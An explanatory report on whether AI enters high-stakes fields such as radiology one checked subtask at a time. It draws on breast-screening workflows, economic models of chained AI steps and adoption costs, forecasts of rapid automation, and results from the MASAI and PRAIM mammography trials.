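# Does AI enter high-stakes industries one subtask at a time?

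## What does it mean for AI to enter an industry one subtask at a time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in many occupations. In a common account of how this happens, a hospital or firm first gives AI one narrow piece of a job, and a person checks the output. Later, AI does several connected pieces and people check less often, until it handles some of the work from start to finish. Whether this account is right matters most in fields such as medicine, where an unnoticed mistake can injure someone. If it is right, regulators and the public have time to learn from a period of supervised use before AI works unsupervised. Otherwise, a system may start working unsupervised without that period.

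### A mammogram from image to letter

Breast screening in England illustrates how a service divides into subtasks. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, the National Health Service (NHS) leaflet for patients, a mammographer usually takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, and the result should arrive within two weeks. *NHS breast screening* (2019), an official diagram, and *Breast screening*, guidance on reading the images, describe the steps in between. Staff move the images into a digital archive, check that none is missing and load any earlier mammograms. A trained reader looks at the images and records an opinion, and a second reader must do the same. If they disagree, the service can send the case to a third reader or a small panel. The readers then return the woman to routine screening, recall her for more tests, or request a repeat X-ray if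 the images are too poor to read. The screening office produces the result letter, and staff check that no case remains open. About 96 in every 100 women learn that they need no further tests. The other four come back for them, and one of the four has cancer.

Each of these actions is a step, or subtask, the smallest piece of work that one can give to a person or a machine. A workflow is the ordered series of steps that turns an input (here, the image) into a finished result (here, the letter).

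AI is an embedded component when it does one step inside a workflow that people still run and answer for. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on a breast image, and a human reader examines the patch and the rest of the breast before recording an opinion. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, describes almost all modern breast AI as "a component of the read". The marking step is augmented, which means that AI does it and a person checks the output before the work goes on. Suppose the software also compares the image with earlier ones and drafts the report, and the reader checks only the draft. The comparison is then an automated step, because no one checks its output separately. These terms follow *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an economic theory of how firms divide work between people and AI, in which a run of AI steps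 with one human check at the end is an "AI chain".

Work is end-to-end when AI completes the workflow for a given case and no person does or checks any step. In breast screening, Vara won European clearance in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. A person still takes the X-rays, so the work is end-to-end only if the workflow is measured from the finished image to the reported result, rather than from the appointment. The narrower measure is more useful here because the medical judgement lies in the reading. The boundaries of a workflow have to be set before looking at the evidence, because otherwise they can be drawn so that almost any system counts as end-to-end, or none does.

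People can also supervise the work more or less closely. A human in the loop approves each result. A human on the loop monitors the whole system and can step in, but doesn't see every case. Approval is a weak check when the reader shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence points the other way. Readers can also sway each other in much this way when no AI is involved. English screening services can have the second reader work blind, without seeing the first reader's opinion, although the paperwork sometimes reveals it. The guidance draws on a 2015 study by Klompenhouwer and others, which suggests that blind reading catches more cancers but also leads to more healthy women being recalled.

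### Three claims that can fail separately

The idea that AI enters an industry one subtask at a time combines three claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The claim about entry is that AI first comes into routine use in a field by doing a single step, with a person checking its output. A system that ran alone from its first day would refute the claim for that field. One candidate is IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in 2018 to look for diabetic eye disease in retinal images in primary care, with no clinician interpreting the result. A system that took over several steps at once when it was introduced would also count against the claim. A defender could reply that IDx-DR does only one step, reading a retina, in caring for a person with diabetes, but almost any system is a single step in something larger. The main test should therefore be whether a person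 checked the output before anyone acted on it, because we can establish this however finely we divide the work.

The claim about growth is that AI's steps join up and human checks become sparser. If so, the number of AI steps per human check should rise over the years. A field where AI stayed at one step for decades would refute the claim, and so would a field where AI spread to many steps but a person still checked each one. Human checks can also become sparser without AI's steps joining up. England screened 2.15 million women aged 45 and over for breast cancer in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). At two readings each, that makes about 4.3 million readings. If the programme replaced one of the two readers with software, human readings would fall by half, but AI would still be doing a single step.

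The last claim is that some or all cases end up with no person involved. "Some" is far easier to satisfy than "all", so anyone who argues for the claim should say which they mean. This claim is also the hardest of the three to refute, because a defender can always reply that it will happen later. A fair test is whether a person still approves every result in a field where AI has matched people at the job for years. If so, the claim has so far failed in that field. A firm or regulator that tried unsupervised AI and then put people back would be stronger evidence against it.

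Permission is weak evidence for the claim, because no screening programme has to use Vara's new mode (The Next Web, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, 2026), and the English guidance still calls for two readers. Economic theory also helps little here. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a person always verifies the last step in a run, so the model doesn't cover work with no human check.

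A field can satisfy one of these claims and not the others. Spell-checkers have flagged words for writers to accept or reject for decades, which fits the claim about entry but contradicts the claim about growth. IDx-DR worked unsupervised from the start, which contradicts the claim about entry. The full account also requires that AI take on checked steps first, then joined steps, then unsupervised cases. Evidence from a single moment cannot show that order, because an AI that does long runs of steps now may have done so from the beginning.

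### Growth across steps and growth across cases

One way automation can spread through a workflow is across steps, with AI doing more of the work on each case. In screening, software that once only marked a patch on an image would also grade it, compare it with earlier images and write the report. A person would still work on every woman's case, but at fewer steps.

AI can also expand from easy cases to hard ones. In case selection, AI finishes the cases it finds easy without a person seeing them, and people review the rest in full. Screening suits this approach because most images show nothing wrong (around 97%, according to Vara).

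Letting software handle only the easy cases can still cause harm, as some arithmetic with the English figures shows. Screening there found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women. If software alone reported half of all cases, and that half contained 1% of the cancers readers now find, about 193 women a year would get an all-clear that the present system would not have given them. Any extra cancers that readers caught because they had fewer images to read would offset that number. The net effect depends largely on how well the software picks out the easy half. That sorting is itself a step, and no person checks the software's judgement that a case is easy.

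Case selection also makes simple comparisons between people and machines misleading. In the same example, the readers' half would hold nearly 18 cancers per 1,000 women, about twice the present rate. The software would have few chances to miss a cancer, largely because of the cases it kept. The readers might well look worse than before because their mix of cases was harder, even if their skill had not changed. An error rate for AI on cleared cases means little until someone measures people on the same cases.

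Automation can reach end-to-end work by growing across steps or across cases. When it grows across steps, the final human check is removed last. Growth across cases can remove people from the easy cases while AI still does only one step, the reading. The claim about unsupervised cases can therefore be true in a field where the claim about growth is false. Any account of a field's progress needs both the number of AI steps per human check and the share of cases that no person sees.

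### Which work is high-stakes

Work is high-stakes when an undetected error can seriously harm someone's health, safety, legal position or finances. The stakes depend on the work and how people use its results. A human check may lower the chance of harm, but the work is still high-stakes.

Rules in both the United States and the European Union can classify an AI system as high-stakes even when a person oversees it. The US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. The EU's AI Act names eight sensitive areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and essential services, and lists the uses within them that count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission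 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid the high-risk classification simply by adding a person to the process.

Both sets of rules make room for small steps. The European Commission's *Article 6* text, which sets the act's classification, exempts systems in the eight areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. The act's introductory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, give as examples sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications. But the Commission's draft would treat several linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A step that is low-risk alone could lose its exemption once it is linked to others, so the European rules would tighten at the point where,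 according to the claim about growth, AI would spread.

Diagnostic radiology is high-stakes almost throughout, and the AI Act separately treats AI in medical devices of this class as high-risk through product law. Translation is high-stakes for texts such as medicine leaflets and asylum seekers' statements, where a wrong dose or date can do serious damage, but not for hotel reviews. Software is also high-stakes only in part, since it includes both the code in infusion pumps and the code in hobbyists' games. Visual effects for film and television mostly fall outside the definition, because a bad shot costs the studio money and perhaps causes some embarrassment.

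Comparing high-stakes fields with low-stakes ones is still useful, because dangerous fields alone could not show what effect the danger has. If AI entered visual effects as it entered radiology, one checked step at a time, then fear of harm cannot be the only reason for starting small, and cost or the limits of the technology must also be part of the reason. If the early stages look alike and only the low-stakes fields drop their last human check, that would suggest that stakes affect the end of the sequence more than its beginning. Translation and software are also useful because the same tool may work on both a contract and a chat message, so the stakes change while the technology stays the same.

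### What four cases can show, and what AI replaces

Radiology, translation, software and visual effects are hand-picked examples, and that selection could produce the pattern of AI entering one subtask at a time. All four handle material that is already digital, so AI can take over a step without a robot or a new building. All four also have a long record of named tools, so their histories can be told as a sequence. A field that AI entered in one leap has no such sequence, and a field where it stuck at the first step attracts little attention. Much of the history also comes from companies with something to sell. Vara's account of its own field describes a direct progression from marking regions to grading them to reporting alone, and the company published it on the day it announced its clearance to report alone. The account may well be accurate. But even if all four fields followed the same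 sequence, they would show that it can happen and give little evidence of how often it does. Estimating that requires a deliberate search for systems that worked alone from the start, and data on the economy as a whole.

The different senses of "replace" are also easy to confuse. AI replaces a step when it does that step in a person's place. It replaces a workflow when it does every step for at least some cases. Replacing an occupation is a much larger change, because most jobs contain several workflows and other work too. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. If AI does the middle three and the data scientist checks only the report, the job survives with three tasks, which are defining the question, presenting the report and the new task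 of checking it.

Mammogram readers are in a similar position. In England they must report at least 5,000 cases a year, and they must also take part in clinics that assess recalled women, reviews of cancers that appear between screenings, and meetings with other specialists. Software that read every mammogram would leave them with all of those other duties. But some services let experienced readers return from retirement to read images without working in the assessment clinics. Reading is nearly their whole job, so the same software would take over most of it.

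## Why would firms automate single steps first?

Automating every step of a workflow would save a firm more labour than automating only one. If firms still begin with one step, either AI is too unreliable at the other steps or automating them costs too much. Economists have studied both explanations, and some of their results suggest that starting with one step is often a mistake.

Most of this work starts from the task-based view of automation, which Restrepo's *Automation* (2023) reviews. On this view, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), an essay on AI and jobs, describes two effects that Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu distinguish. Machines displace people from some tasks, and new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, such as checking AI output.

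The steps of a workflow depend on one another, which makes it harder to explain why firms would automate them one at a time. Someone who compares a mammogram with another woman's earlier images, for example, will write a wrong report, however carefully they do everything else. If the steps were independent, the explanation would be simple. Machines become good at some tasks before others, so firms would automate each task when the machine became cheaper than the person.

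### What a check costs

Demirer and colleagues build this dependence into their model. A firm has to complete a workflow using as little of its workers' time as possible. Doing a step by hand takes a fixed time. Giving it to AI takes t/q on average, where t is the time a worker needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and q is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The worker tries again after each failure, so the step needs 1/q attempts on average. If prompting and checking take four minutes and the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the step takes five minutes on average.

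The worker checks only the last step of an AI chain, so one attempt at the whole chain takes no more of the worker's time than one attempt at that step. But the chain succeeds only if every step does, so longer chains fail more often. The worker's expected time is t/(q₁ × q₂ × ...), where t is the time for one attempt at the last step and each q is the probability that one of the steps succeeds.

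The economists illustrate this with three consecutive steps. The numbers are invented, and the units could be minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance of success | Cheapest way to do the step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the fastest method for each step separately, the workflow takes 35.4 minutes. If it gives all three steps to AI as a chain, the workflow takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The chain is faster even though only about one attempt in four succeeds, because each attempt takes the worker only four minutes.

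Nearly all of the saving comes from step 1. It takes 25 minutes by hand, and checking the AI's version would take as long, but inside the chain nobody has to do the step or check it. Step 2 is in the chain, even though a person does it much better than the AI, because a person working on it would break the chain and step 1 would then need its own check. Without step 1 there would be no reason to include step 2, because chaining only steps 2 and 3 would bring the total to 39.8 minutes, slightly more than the 39 minutes it takes to do everything by hand.

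The saving therefore depends on the strong assumption that a four-minute check of step 3 will reveal any mistake in step 1, even though checking step 1 directly takes 25 minutes. That may be true where an early mistake makes the final result visibly wrong. It is much less likely in breast screening, where a report can read well even when the software has missed a tumour.

### Why the order of the steps matters

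The same steps can be worth automating in one order and not in another. In a second example, Demirer and colleagues take two steps that are easy for AI (8 minutes by hand, 6 to prompt and check, 70% success) and two that are hard (6 by hand, 3.5 to prompt and check, 30% success). When the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the workflow takes 28 minutes. Automating an easy step on its own would take 6/0.7, or 8.6 minutes, more than the 8 minutes by hand, and any chain that included a hard step would fail too often.

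When the two easy steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them in about 12.2 minutes (6/(0.7 × 0.7)), instead of 16 by hand. The total falls to about 24.2 minutes because one check now covers two steps, even though the AI is no better than before. Data on occupations and business processes broadly fit the prediction that AI steps cluster in this way.

Burnham uses teaching as an example in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Lecturers prepare material in advance, so AI can do several steps in a row before anyone needs to check its work. Tutors do similar work in a continuous exchange with a student, whose replies keep interrupting any chain of AI steps.

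Order also matters for the effect of better AI. In a third example, the firm has one hard step and one easy step, and a single number measures the quality of the AI, with 1 meaning that it never fails. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives AI the easy step and checks the result. Above 0.92, it chains the two steps. This is the order in the common account of how AI spreads. Total time falls only from 14 minutes to about 10.3 as quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, then falls to 4 as quality rises from 0.92 to 1. A firm whose AI is between 0.5 and 0.92 could easily conclude that better AI brings it little.

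### When one step pays before two

The third example produces the familiar order partly because of the numbers in it. The second example doesn't produce it, because the firm there goes straight from no AI to a chain of two. A simpler case gives the general condition. The derivation below uses the formulas of Demirer and colleagues, who don't state the result themselves.

Suppose a long workflow consists of identical steps. Each takes m minutes by hand and t minutes to prompt and check, and the AI succeeds at each with probability q. If the firm retries after each failure, a single AI step takes t/q minutes on average, so it saves time when q is greater than t/m. A chain of two steps that is prompted and checked only once takes t/q² minutes on average and replaces 2m minutes of manual work, so it saves time when q² is greater than t/(2m). As AI improves, q rises, and the firm adopts whichever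 option saves time first. That is the single step if t is less than half of m and the chain if t is more than half of m. If t is half of m, both start to save time at the same value of q.

A firm automates a single step first if checking the AI's work takes less than half as long as doing the step by hand. For example, when checking takes a quarter of the manual time, automating a single step saves time once the AI succeeds 25% of the time, while automating a chain of two saves time only from 35%. If checking takes more than half as long, a chain of two or more steps becomes worthwhile first. When checking takes three quarters of the manual time, as it did for the easy steps in the second example, a single step needs a success rate of 75%, but a chain of two needs only 61%. The AI in that example succeeded 70% of the time, so it was worth using on two neighbouring steps but not on one. When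 checking takes as long as the manual work, automating a single step never saves time, but automating a chain of three does from a success rate of about 69%.

In this model, whether AI enters by a single checked step depends on how long the step takes to check compared with how long it takes to do, which varies between fields. A writer can judge a suggested spelling at a glance, but confirming that a mammogram is normal means looking at the whole image, which is most of the work of reading it. A screening service would therefore save little time if a person reread every image after the software. Services may still buy such software to miss fewer cancers, but the model leaves out that motive because the firm in it cares only about its workers' time.

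The same algebra gives the best chain length once the firm uses AI. A chain of n steps takes time t/(n × qⁿ) for each step it covers. Adding one more step lowers that time if q is greater than n/(n+1), so the best chain has n steps when q lies between (n−1)/n and n/(n+1). The table shows the best length for four success rates. Its last column assumes that each extra step adds half as much checking time as the first, rather than that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one.

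| Chance that AI gets a step right | Best chain length | Chance that an attempt at that chain succeeds | Worker's time per step, in checks | Best length if each extra step adds half a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 36% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 70% | 3 | 34% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 90% | about 10 | 35% | 0.29 | 3 |
| 99% | about 100 | 37% | 0.03 | about 10 |

If checking time is fixed, the single-step stage in the model is very short. It ends when AI gets half of its steps right, and at 90% the firm should let AI run for about ten steps between checks. Spell-checkers passed that level long ago, yet people still check their corrections one at a time. The model gives firms a reason to start with one step, at least where checks are quick, but very little reason to stay there.

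Several of the model's assumptions help to explain the gap. It assumes that checks are perfect and that undetected errors do no harm. This matters a great deal because nearly two thirds of attempts at the best chain fail, and the worker has to recognise every failure. The model also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. In practice, an AI system that misreads an unusual scan will often misread it again, and the worker will have to do the work by hand.

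The assumption about checking time may be the most important one. Demirer and colleagues correctly point out that chaining keeps its basic advantage if each step in a chain adds a modest amount of checking time, but this extra time greatly shortens the best chain. In the last column, half a check per extra step cuts the best chain from ten steps to three at a 90% success rate, and at 70% the firm goes back to checking every step. If each extra step added a full check, chaining would not be worthwhile at any success rate. In high-stakes work, the person who signs the result may well want to look at every part of it, in which case firms could keep checking steps one at a time for a long time, even with very good AI.

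### When one step alone is not worth automating

The O-ring model also casts doubt on one-at-a-time adoption. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole. The economist Michael Kremer first applied this idea to production in 1993, and its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the idea with a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe.

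In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. In an invented example, this makes it worthwhile to automate two tasks but not one. A worker splits the day equally among three tasks, and each task's quality equals its share of the day. The output is worth $1,000 multiplied by all three qualities, or $37. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.5. With one machine, the worker spends half the day on each remaining task and the output is worth $125. With two, the worker spends the whole day on the last task and the output is worth $250. If each machine costs $100, one machine leaves the firm with $25, less than the $37 it gets with none, while two leave it with $50. A third machine would be a mistake because it would do the last task only half as well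 as the worker.

Gans concludes that firms may adopt "a package of tools rather than move through a tidy sequence". In the model, as long as some task still needs a person, automating the others can raise the value of that task, and with it labour income. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and spends the time on diagnoses that combine several kinds of evidence. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb argue that forecasts that add up the exposed tasks in a job will overstate job losses.

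Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, reaches a related result by considering learning by doing. Doing one task often makes a person better at another, as when a lawyer who has read all the documents argues the case more effectively. If AI can read the documents but cannot argue the case, the lawyer may still read some of them. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster therefore adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because it makes sense to use the machine fully only then. Trammell expects larger gains if machines can also learn by doing across a wider range of tasks than any one person can.

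These results count against the claim that AI enters one subtask at a time, at least as a rule for what firms ought to do. But they are theoretical, and a firm can only automate all the steps together if AI does each of them well enough. Where AI is good at one step and poor at the neighbouring ones, the firm can only choose between automating that step and automating none.

### Why the first purchase is often small

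Adoption costs give firms a reason to automate single steps first. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models automation with a fixed cost for each task, such as training or adapting a model, which the firm pays once however often it uses the result. This favours using AI for tasks that an organisation repeats many times. Suppose that software for reading mammograms cost £4.3 million to develop and test. Spread over the roughly 4.3 million readings that England's programme needs each year, this would come to about £1 a reading, while a clinic that did 10,000 readings a year would pay £430 for each. An organisation that pays separately for every step will therefore start with the one it repeats most, and a small organisation may not automate any.

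Lashkari and colleagues apply the model to computer vision, using US data for 2023 and estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper. Scale accounts for about 63% of the differences between tasks in how well AI competes with people. They project that 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, will have automated with computer vision by 2035, a pace they call rapid.

General-purpose language models weaken the argument for text and code, because one system can do many tasks without separate training for each. Demirer and colleagues take the opposite extreme and treat AI use as free once a firm has a subscription. Medicine is probably still closer to Lashkari's case, because a manufacturer has to test software and get it cleared for each medical use, which is a fixed cost per task whatever model the software runs on.

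A firm also has to fit AI into the work around the step. In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) treat an organisation as a set of interacting tasks. Decisions that rely on AI predictions vary more than decisions that follow a fixed rule, and this causes trouble when other parts of the organisation depend on them. For example, if screening software recalls 80 women one week and 30 the next, an assessment clinic with staff and rooms for 50 will have too many patients in the first week and too few in the second. Modular organisations, whose parts work independently of one another, have less trouble with this variation.

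The same three economists later distinguished point solutions from system solutions in their book *Power and Prediction* (2022). A point solution improves one procedure, and a firm can adopt it without changing anything else. A system solution is worthwhile only if the firm also changes the procedures that depend on it. Software that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram is a point solution, because the reader, the clinic and the results letter stay the same. Software that clears half of all women without a reader is closer to a system solution, because the service would have to decide how many readers to employ, how to keep their skills up when they see mostly difficult cases, and what to tell the women. Point solutions usually come first because a single manager can approve one, and this explanation applies whether or not AI could already do more.

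Job boundaries have a similar effect. Demirer and colleagues hold each worker's job fixed in the short run, so in practice a chain can cover only steps that one person already does. In breast screening, the service would have to redraw three jobs to create a chain from archive to letter. Firms can redraw jobs in the long run, but each hand-off between workers takes time because someone has to explain what is done and what is left. In one of the paper's examples, hand-offs raise the cost of giving three tasks to three specialists from 9 to 18.5. Demirer and colleagues cannot say whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower, because it reduces the skill that a broad job needs but also shortens hand-offs.

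### Gradual spread or a leap to whole jobs

In all of these models, a firm can respond at once to changes in the quality of AI. Real organisations take years to buy a system and learn to use it, and AI improves in the meantime. Two well-known essays draw opposite conclusions from this delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and through ordinary processes. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building a product on it, such as an AI code editor, and from diffusion, in which people first adopt the product and then adapt their work to it. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a model that passes examinations may still make a poor product. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and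 Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it is adopted. On their account, high-stakes industries would go through a long period of partial, supervised use.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that firms would skip much of the stage of automating one step at a time. He expected AI companies to produce a "drop-in remote worker" within a few years, an AI system that would join a firm much as a new employee does, use the same computer and messaging tools as everyone else, and take on whole projects. Firms would need far less effort to start using it than to build a special tool for each task. Many would still be integrating earlier, weaker models when it arrived, so the economic effect could come suddenly.

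Both sides expect firms to adopt current tools slowly. They disagree about whether slow adoption will spread the change out or only delay it until something easier to adopt appears. The identical-steps calculation shows how a delay can turn gradual improvement into a jump. Suppose a hospital group needs three years to choose and install a system, and in that time the AI goes from getting 40% of steps right to getting 95% right. If checking takes little effort, AI is best used for single checked steps at the start and for chains of about twenty steps by the end. A hospital that began buying at the end would skip the single-step stage.

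A drop-in AI worker would remove only some of the reasons for starting small. It would cut the fixed cost of automating each task, and it could take over steps from several jobs without special software. Someone would still have to check its work, and how long that takes would depend as much on the task as on the AI.

In 2026 the two camps came closer to agreeing on the question, though not on the answer. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology view remains correct unless there is some future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan added that no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational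 change would limit the pace more than progress in capabilities would. They also announced a new research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, argued that such a discontinuity was close. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel also cites figures from AI companies, including Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development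 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that figure is a fair measure, an organisation can go within six months from using AI as an assistant to letting it lead a quarter of the work.

Results in mathematics and AI research are easier to check than results in most high-stakes work. A computer can check a formal proof with almost no human time, and an AI company can often tell from an experiment whether a new training method works. In the chaining model, t is then close to zero, so it is worth having AI do long chains of steps even when it fails often. A screening service, by contrast, may learn that an all-clear was wrong only when a cancer appears months or years later. The mathematics results, though impressive, therefore give little direct support for a leap in medicine. Patel argues for that leap indirectly, on the grounds that AI that does AI research would become better than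 doctors at medicine as well.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a follow-up discussion from later in November, Patel calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel says the models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. Trammell's theory suggests this gap would matter because much of the value of doing one task comes from learning that helps with the next.

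The remaining disagreement is largely about odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other speaker, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If Erdil is right, hospitals and regulators have about 14 years to try AI on single steps, combine some of them and find out where the checks fail. If Kokotajlo is right, many hospitals would still be choosing their first AI tools when AI that outperformed their specialists became available.

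## Has AI in radiology moved from marking images to reporting them alone?

According to Vara, companies such as iCAD and Hologic established programs that mark suspicious regions on images in the early 2000s. In September 2026, Vara itself won European permission to report some mammograms without a radiologist. These two end points fit the common account of how AI spreads, but the stages between them fit it less well, because the software mostly took over more of one step, reading the images, and combined it with few other steps.

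### From a mark on an image to a finished report

The early programs did computer-aided detection (CADe), which marks regions for the radiologist to look at without rating how suspicious they are. Vara says these programs repeatedly marked too many harmless regions. A radiologist has to examine and dismiss each of those, so a tool that marks too many can add work instead of saving it.

Computer-aided diagnosis, or CADx, spread with deep learning about ten years ago. The software grades how suspicious a finding looks or classifies it as, for example, a mass or a calcification (a small calcium deposit). Many products now both mark and grade findings, but the radiologist still reads the whole image.

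Triage software analyzes images as they arrive and moves urgent ones, such as a head scan that may show bleeding, up the worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan eventually, so a mistake by the software usually just delays the reading. Triage goes further in breast screening, where the software's score for each mammogram determines how many people read it. A mistake there can mean that one fewer person checks the image.

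When AI acts as an independent second reader, its opinion counts in the same way as a radiologist's. Vara (2025) announced European certification for this use in October 2025 and said its product was the only one on the market with that permission. In a programme that reads every mammogram twice, the AI would supply one opinion and a radiologist the other, so a person would still read every image, though nobody would check the AI's reading directly.

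The remaining function, reporting clearly normal examinations without a radiologist, came to chest X-rays before mammograms. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit planned for each hospital to start with an audit of old images, then have radiologists review the software's reports for a time before it worked alone. A hospital that followed this plan would move from supervised to unsupervised use of one product without first spending years using tools that mark images.

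### What the MASAI trial found

The best randomised evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

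In the AI group, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. This rule alone explains nearly all of the reduction in readings. If 90 women in 100 have one reading and 10 have two, the total is 110 readings instead of 200, a fall of 45%, compared with the 44.2% measured in the trial.

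Screening with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the increase as 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 51%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that in the trial's earlier interim results, on the first 80,033 women, the increase was about 20% and just short of statistical significance.

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that a programme misses fewer, so researchers have to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

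MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the AI group passed if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. It did, though narrowly. The result is compatible with a third fewer interval cancers and also with 18% more, which would be about 32 extra cases per 100,000 women. Lund University, which ran the trial, leads its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, with fewer missed cancers. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

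Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial cannot yet distinguish the two groups.

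MASAI supports cutting two readers to one for most women. It gives much less support for cutting one to none, because a radiologist read every image. In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions*, the software version MASAI used gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. These results suggest that if nobody had read the images that scored 1 to 9, screening would have missed about one in eight of these cancers with the older version and one in fifteen with the newer.

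### What PRAIM found, and how its radiologists chose

The largest study of AI in breast screening so far is PRAIM, which ran at 12 sites in the German programme from July 2021 to February 2023. It included 463,094 women and 119 radiologists (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). According to MedTech Dive, Vara funded the study, which used its software. Bunk is Vara's chief technology officer.

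PRAIM kept double reading and added two software functions. The first tagged examinations that the software judged clearly normal. The second, a "safety net", covered examinations it judged highly suspicious. The radiologist read the image without help, and if they called it normal, an alert showed them the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider. Showing the region only after the radiologist had formed an opinion reduces the risk of automation bias.

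After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled women for more tests at about the same rate in both groups.

The adjustment matters because PRAIM did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in Vara's viewer, and could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing. An examination joined the AI group if at least one of its two readers opened it there. Some radiologists read the images tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had better tools for difficult cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to replace their planned analysis with a method that gives the most weight to examinations that readers were about equally likely to open with or without the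 AI.

Without the weights, radiologists recalled more women in the AI group than in the control group (44.5 per 1,000 versus 38.4), but with them, they recalled slightly fewer (37.4 versus 38.3). Eisemann and colleagues tested the weighting, for example on a placebo comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and it correctly found almost none. But weighting can only correct for influences that researchers know about and record. If a radiologist switched viewers because something on the image looked odd, the data would not show it.

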